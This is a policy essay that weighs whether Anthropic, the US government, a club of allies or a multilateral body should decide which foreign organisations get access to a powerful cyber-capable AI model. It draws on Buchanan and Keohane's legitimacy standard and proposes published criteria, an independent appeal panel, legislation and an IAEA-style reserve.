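*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) proposed a standard for bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the International Monetary Fund. It calls an institution legitimate if it has the right to rule, whether or not people believe it does. A legitimate institution can make unjust decisions, but people have a moral reason to respect its rules even when they disagree with them. If Anthropic's authority over access to its models were legitimate in this sense, a government it refused would have a moral reason to accept the refusal rather than obtain the model through a front company.

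In some theories, an institution has the right to rule because the people or states under its rules consented to them, and in others because it provides benefits that they could not get otherwise.

Buchanan and Keohane think neither the consent of states nor good results are enough to give an institution the right to decide. Many governments are undemocratic, so they have no authority of their own to pass on, and requiring every state's agreement would give "a legitimacy veto to tyrannies". A weak democracy's consent may be barely voluntary, because staying out of a body like the WTO would harm it too much. Democratic governments also tend to neglect foreigners, who cannot vote for them. Good results are hard for outsiders to verify, and people disagree about which results an institution should aim for.

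Their standard therefore combines the two. An institution should normally have the continuing consent of democratic states that respect rights, and it should meet four further conditions:

- **Minimal moral acceptability:** It must not persist in serious injustices, especially violations of the least disputed human rights, such as physical security.
- **Comparative benefit:** It must provide something people could not get without it. Its legitimacy is in doubt if a feasible alternative would do much better.
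- **Integrity:** Its conduct must broadly match its stated procedures and goals. The IMF fell short in the 1990s, when it enforced its lending conditions less strictly on countries with powerful patrons.
- **Openness to challenge:** It must justify its more controversial decisions publicly and release enough information for outsiders to dispute them. Outsiders must also be able to dispute whom the institution answers to.

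Openness matters so much because insiders usually know more than anyone else. Buchanan and Keohane compare a secretive institution to someone selling a used car who won't let a mechanic examine it, so that the buyer can reasonably assume something is wrong. But they allow an institution to miss one or two of the other three conditions if it could correct the fault and the alternatives are worse.

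The standard was written for intergovernmental bodies, not companies, though Keohane later adapted it to places without strong governments or democratic publics. It is still useful for judging Anthropic because the company does something close to ruling. A company needs no right to rule just to turn a customer away, but Anthropic also sets conditions for foreign organisations, monitors whether they comply and cuts off those that don't. It does this with a product that governments need and few others can supply.

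### What the United Nations expects of companies

In 2011 the UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which apply to companies but are not legally binding. Under them, a company should avoid causing or contributing to human rights abuses, and should try to prevent abuses directly linked to its products through its business relationships. It should assess the risks, consult people who might be harmed, act on what it learns and report what it did. It should also offer a complaints process that is accessible, predictable and transparent.

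Suppose an interior ministry with a record of spying on journalists got Mythos and used it to break into journalists' phones. Anthropic would arguably have contributed to the abuse if it had ignored that record. The principles therefore support refusing some governments. They give less support to a claim that Anthropic should grant access, because if criminals attack a hospital that was refused access, the criminals cause the harm.

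That defence is weaker where Anthropic's own work increases the danger, as it can for organisations that are slow to install its partners' fixes. Anthropic should probably consider those organisations in its assessment even though they are not its customers.

### The case for the developer

A developer learns what its model can do before anyone else, because it runs the first tests. It can also act within days. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that a US licensing system for AI models would need new legislation from Congress, and that the usual procedures for making regulations may be too slow for AI. If Anthropic had waited for such a system in April, it would have had to keep Mythos from defenders or release it without an approved list of users.

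But a company that knows its model does not necessarily know the applicants. Anthropic could measure how often Mythos wrote a working exploit, but it had no special knowledge of which Indonesian banks were well run or which Kenyan agency protected the power grid. The need for speed also justifies an emergency decision better than a permanent arrangement. Anthropic had reason to choose its first partners quickly, but it did not publish detailed requirements for direct access until October.

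Companies also have a general right to refuse a sale. Buchanan and Keohane warn against "duty dumping", which means assigning a duty to an institution merely because it has the resources and nobody else is acting. A hospital's need for Mythos does not by itself oblige Anthropic to provide it. This is a good argument against requiring Anthropic to serve every applicant, but it does not justify choosing between applicants on any grounds the company likes. Competition law already limits refusals by some dominant suppliers. The European Commission, for example, made SWIFT open its network. But such a case might take longer than an AI developer's lead lasts.

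The developer would also get much of the blame if it sold a dangerous model to everyone and criminals used it to shut down hospitals. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports holding companies liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. If a company is responsible for harm done with its product, it needs some control over who can use the product.

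Anthropic would be blamed if an approved user attacked someone, but it would lose very little if it refused a bank access and thieves then robbed that bank through a flaw that Mythos could have found. A company that wants to avoid blame will therefore refuse too many applicants, and is especially likely to refuse small foreign organisations it knows little about.

### The case against it

Anthropic chose its first partners without a published standard, and it still does not say how it rates particular countries. It has good reason to keep some fraud checks secret, since detailed criteria would teach spies what to fake. That reason does not justify hiding a country's rating, because a spy cannot rewrite a country's laws to pass.

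An applicant refused by Anthropic can reapply after seven days or try OpenAI, but neither option provides an independent judge. OpenAI may have the same doubts, and both companies need to stay on good terms with Washington.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in whom it trusts. Project Glasswing's launch partners included Amazon and Google, which both invest in the company and sell its models through their clouds. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's concern about AI is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions, since he was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's plans to go public. Amodei (2026) had already acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can make AI's risks more acute.

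In reply, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. Its refusal to serve Chinese-owned companies is an example. Mowshowitz agrees that the company sometimes does the right thing when that hurts its business, but says it doesn't always. Amazon and Google would belong on almost any list of companies whose software needs protecting, so a neutral judge might have chosen them too. But outsiders can't tell how much commercial ties affected the less obvious choices, because Anthropic does not publish its reasons.

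The most serious objection is that a company has no standing to judge governments. If Anthropic adopted Narendra Modi's proposal to give democracies access, it would have to decide whether an elected government that jails its opponents still counted as a democracy, and when an ally becoming less democratic should lose access. It might also have to choose between rival claimants to the same government. After Myanmar's army seized power in 2021, the ousted government's ambassador kept the country's seat at the United Nations for years, while the army controlled the ministries in the capital. If both sides asked for Mythos to defend the country's networks, Anthropic's decision would help one side in a civil war.

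A company could avoid some of these judgements by following a public source, such as the UN's decisions about who represents a country. It could also choose agencies by the work they do, regardless of the kind of government they serve. Neither method is enough, because an agency that protects hospitals may also spy on dissidents, and under the Guiding Principles a company should consider that risk.

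Anthropic can reasonably judge whether a particular agency is likely to use the model for abuse, because suppliers of dangerous goods have to make such judgements. But it should probably let public bodies decide which governments are lawful or democratic enough to deserve help.

### Four ways to decide

The alternatives to a company acting alone are the US executive, a club of allied states and a multilateral body open to all countries. Any of them could fail minimal moral acceptability by knowingly giving the model to a government that used it to persecute people. They differ more on the other conditions. The entries for the club and the multilateral body are predictions, since neither controls access to AI models today.

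| Arrangement | Consent | Comparative benefit | Integrity | Openness to challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company alone | Customers agree to its terms; refused governments have no say | Acts quickly and knows the model | Defensive aims, but commercial interests that outsiders cannot easily assess | Some published criteria; no independent appeal |
| US executive alone | American voters, indirectly | Can impose one policy on every American developer | Required a licence ten days after disclaiming mandatory licensing | Unpublished framework; limited court review |
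| Club of allies | Member governments | Could share testing and agree on rules | Depends on applying the same criteria to members and outsiders | Probably published criteria; weak rights for outsiders |
| Multilateral body | Most governments, including undemocratic ones | Broad participation, but no control over the models | Depends on keeping promises without control of supply | Open debate, but decisions may be slow or blocked |

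The case for a company acting alone was strongest in April, when nobody else was ready to manage access. Buchanan and Keohane make allowance for situations where the alternatives are grim, and by that standard Anthropic's first selection of who got access was defensible. The same argument is weaker in December, because governments and the company have had eight months to design something better.

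An elected government has a better claim than a company to make foreign policy, and American voters can remove theirs. But foreigners can't, and in June the Commerce Department barred almost all of them from using two models. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, criticised the department for acting without published criteria or notice. Two weeks later, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get a model approved.

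Secrecy also makes favouritism easier. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, points out that the president could secretly make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that he has done so. A foreign government could face the same favouritism and have fewer ways to discover it.

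A club of allies would probably have clearer rules. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes starting with a network of ten governments that already work together on measuring and testing AI, then adding India, Israel, the Netherlands and Taiwan. Members would first recognise each other's security evaluations, then agree on common tests, and much later coordinate export controls. This would save companies from repeating similar tests in each country and let allies learn more about the American models they use.

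Even if allies consented, the countries with the most reason to complain would still have no say. Buchanan and Keohane note that democracies tend to be richer than other states, so a body that answers only to them may harm the world's poorest people. Kenya would have little reason to accept a refusal from a group it could not join. India's experience with the older supplier regimes suggests that a country may stop objecting to such a group once it has joined.

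A body open to every state would address that complaint, but it could not supply anything unless the United States and its companies cooperated. If its decisions required unanimous agreement, one government could block them. It would be better suited to narrow tasks, such as holding an emergency reserve, where states can agree on criteria in advance, than to deciding about each new model.

None of the four fully meets the standard, so it makes more sense to divide the work. A developer could withhold a dangerous model in an emergency, a public authority could set the rules for longer restrictions, and an independent panel could hear complaints from people in other countries.

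### Published criteria and an independent appeal

Anthropic could publish the reasons for its country ratings and the number of applications it accepts and refuses from each country. It could also disclose which decisions involved American officials. A refused applicant should get enough explanation to correct a mistake. For example, if Anthropic confused a bank in Jakarta with a sanctioned firm of the same name, the bank could send its registration documents.

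Published criteria can still be too vague to contest. A rule based on a country's "legal environment" could justify almost any decision. Fully explaining a decision, however, might reveal how Anthropic detects spies or disclose a government's secrets. The company could give the applicant a general reason and share the details with an independent panel.

Meta, which owns Facebook, has had a panel of this kind since 2020. Its Oversight Board can overturn the company's decisions about particular posts, and a trust that Meta funds pays for the board's work. An AI panel with members from several regions and a deadline measured in days could similarly order Anthropic to reconsider an application.

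Karpf's criticism of another Anthropic proposal would also apply to the panel. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with employee-like access. Karpf replies that poorly paid evaluators would soon look for jobs at the company they were checking, while well-paid ones might depend on its money. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Several developers could fund the panel jointly and ban its members from joining them for some years, but the panel still could not overrule an order from the US government.

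### A place for every national cyber agency

A developer could promise to give one public cyber agency in each country access or publish a specific reason for refusing. The number of agencies would be manageable, since the United Nations has 193 members and about 200 organisations already had Mythos Preview in mid-June.

The computing need not cost much either. Anthropic's thousand or so runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000. Searches of that size for 193 agencies would cost less than $4 million in total, compared with the $100 million in credits that Anthropic offered its Glasswing partners. Agencies would need much more money for staff to check the findings and repair the systems.

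A promise of universal access would also cover governments that hack other countries or their own citizens, so someone has to decide whom to exclude. Developers could reduce the risk by giving some agencies only a scanning service that suggests repairs but doesn't let them direct the model. Hospitals and power companies in a state with two rival governments might get this service without either government controlling it.

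Washington could still withdraw the access, so the promise would be only as reliable as American law.

### A law with judicial review

Congress could limit what both companies and the president can do. In a policy framework published in June, Anthropic (2026) suggested giving a government agency power to block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. The proposal covers developers that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

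Anthropic listed several ways to stop the agency from abusing this power. The agency might have to ask a court to impose a restriction, and could do so only for specified violations, such as a missing risk report or an evaluation that found a significant catastrophic risk. It would have to treat equally capable models alike, and developers could get a fast court review. These limits would have made it hard for officials to single out Anthropic's models if others had the same abilities.

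Rasser proposes a new agency with a deadline for each step. It would normally review a model for up to 30 days before release. After a credible warning of an acute threat, it would have 72 hours to examine the claim and could then impose a temporary order. The order would lapse unless the agency produced an independently validated finding and a written decision within 30 days. The agency could also require less than a ban. If there were a narrow way around a model's safeguards, for example, it could require a patch and extra monitoring.

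Any regulator could become too close to the industry, but Rasser argues that the existing system is already more vulnerable to this. He points to the June shutdown, which began after Amazon's chief executive reportedly took his researchers' findings directly to the Treasury secretary. Rasser would give the agency's leaders fixed terms and fund it from taxes, not industry fees. The agency would probably be built from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has about 30 staff and has received roughly $30 million in total since 2024. An adequate version would cost around $84 million to $100 million a year, according to the proposals he cites.

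On 30 November Amodei proposed legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and slower development overall. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the plan includes a 60-to-90-day wait before a new model can help develop the next one. Amodei also suggested giving the government authority to block training or releases.

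David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture" because startups, unlike large laboratories, could not absorb its fixed costs. A high spending threshold like the one in Anthropic's June framework would answer much of this objection. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models that people can download and customise, and such a threshold could exempt the developers of those models.

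Mowshowitz has the opposite criticism of Amodei. He supports the plan's limits on overriding state laws, but considers what Anthropic treats as best safety practice "woefully inadequate". Karpf's objection to Amodei's earlier essay was that AI companies were trying to design their own oversight. The November plan partly addresses this by proposing laws that would bind everyone, though Anthropic would still have helped to write them.

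These proposals share a more basic weakness for foreign customers. They mostly set rules for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release, not who should have access when it isn't. Anthropic's framework would let a developer challenge a restriction in court, but that would not help a Kenyan agency if the developer agreed with the restriction or had itself refused the agency access. A law meant to protect foreign applicants would need to give them their own complaint procedure.

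Any such law may take a long time to pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* observes that disagreements over definitions and scope have often held up legislation. Londono (2026) notes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that a bill would also have to survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Congress had passed no new law in response.

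### A fuel bank for AI

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, owns a reserve of low-enriched uranium at a plant in Ust-Kamenogorsk, Kazakhstan. The reserve partly addresses governments' fear of losing access to nuclear fuel. The IAEA's board approved the idea in 2010, and donors including the United States, the European Union and the United Arab Emirates contributed about $150 million. By the end of 2019 the reserve held 90 tonnes, enough to make the fuel for one large reactor.

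A state can buy from the bank at the market price if exceptional circumstances interrupt its supply and it cannot get fuel elsewhere. It must have a full inspection agreement in force, and the agency must have found no sign that the state diverted nuclear material. Because the criteria are set in advance of any crisis, a supplier that has quarrelled with the buyer has no say in the decision.

An AI version could protect agencies that already had access to a restricted model. If an agency lost access for reasons unrelated to its own conduct, developers would have agreed in advance to keep serving it through a neutral operator, perhaps for 90 days. The EU's cyber agency would have qualified in June.

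The American government would have to accept the scheme before a crisis, because otherwise it could later order the company not to supply the operator. The operator could store the weights outside the United States, but anyone who stole them could make unlimited copies, whereas reactor fuel gets used up. The reserve would also need frequent updates, unlike stored uranium.

Countries could create a more practical reserve by pooling computers to run open-weight models. They would not need an AI company's permission, but they would have to agree on a host that none of them distrusted.
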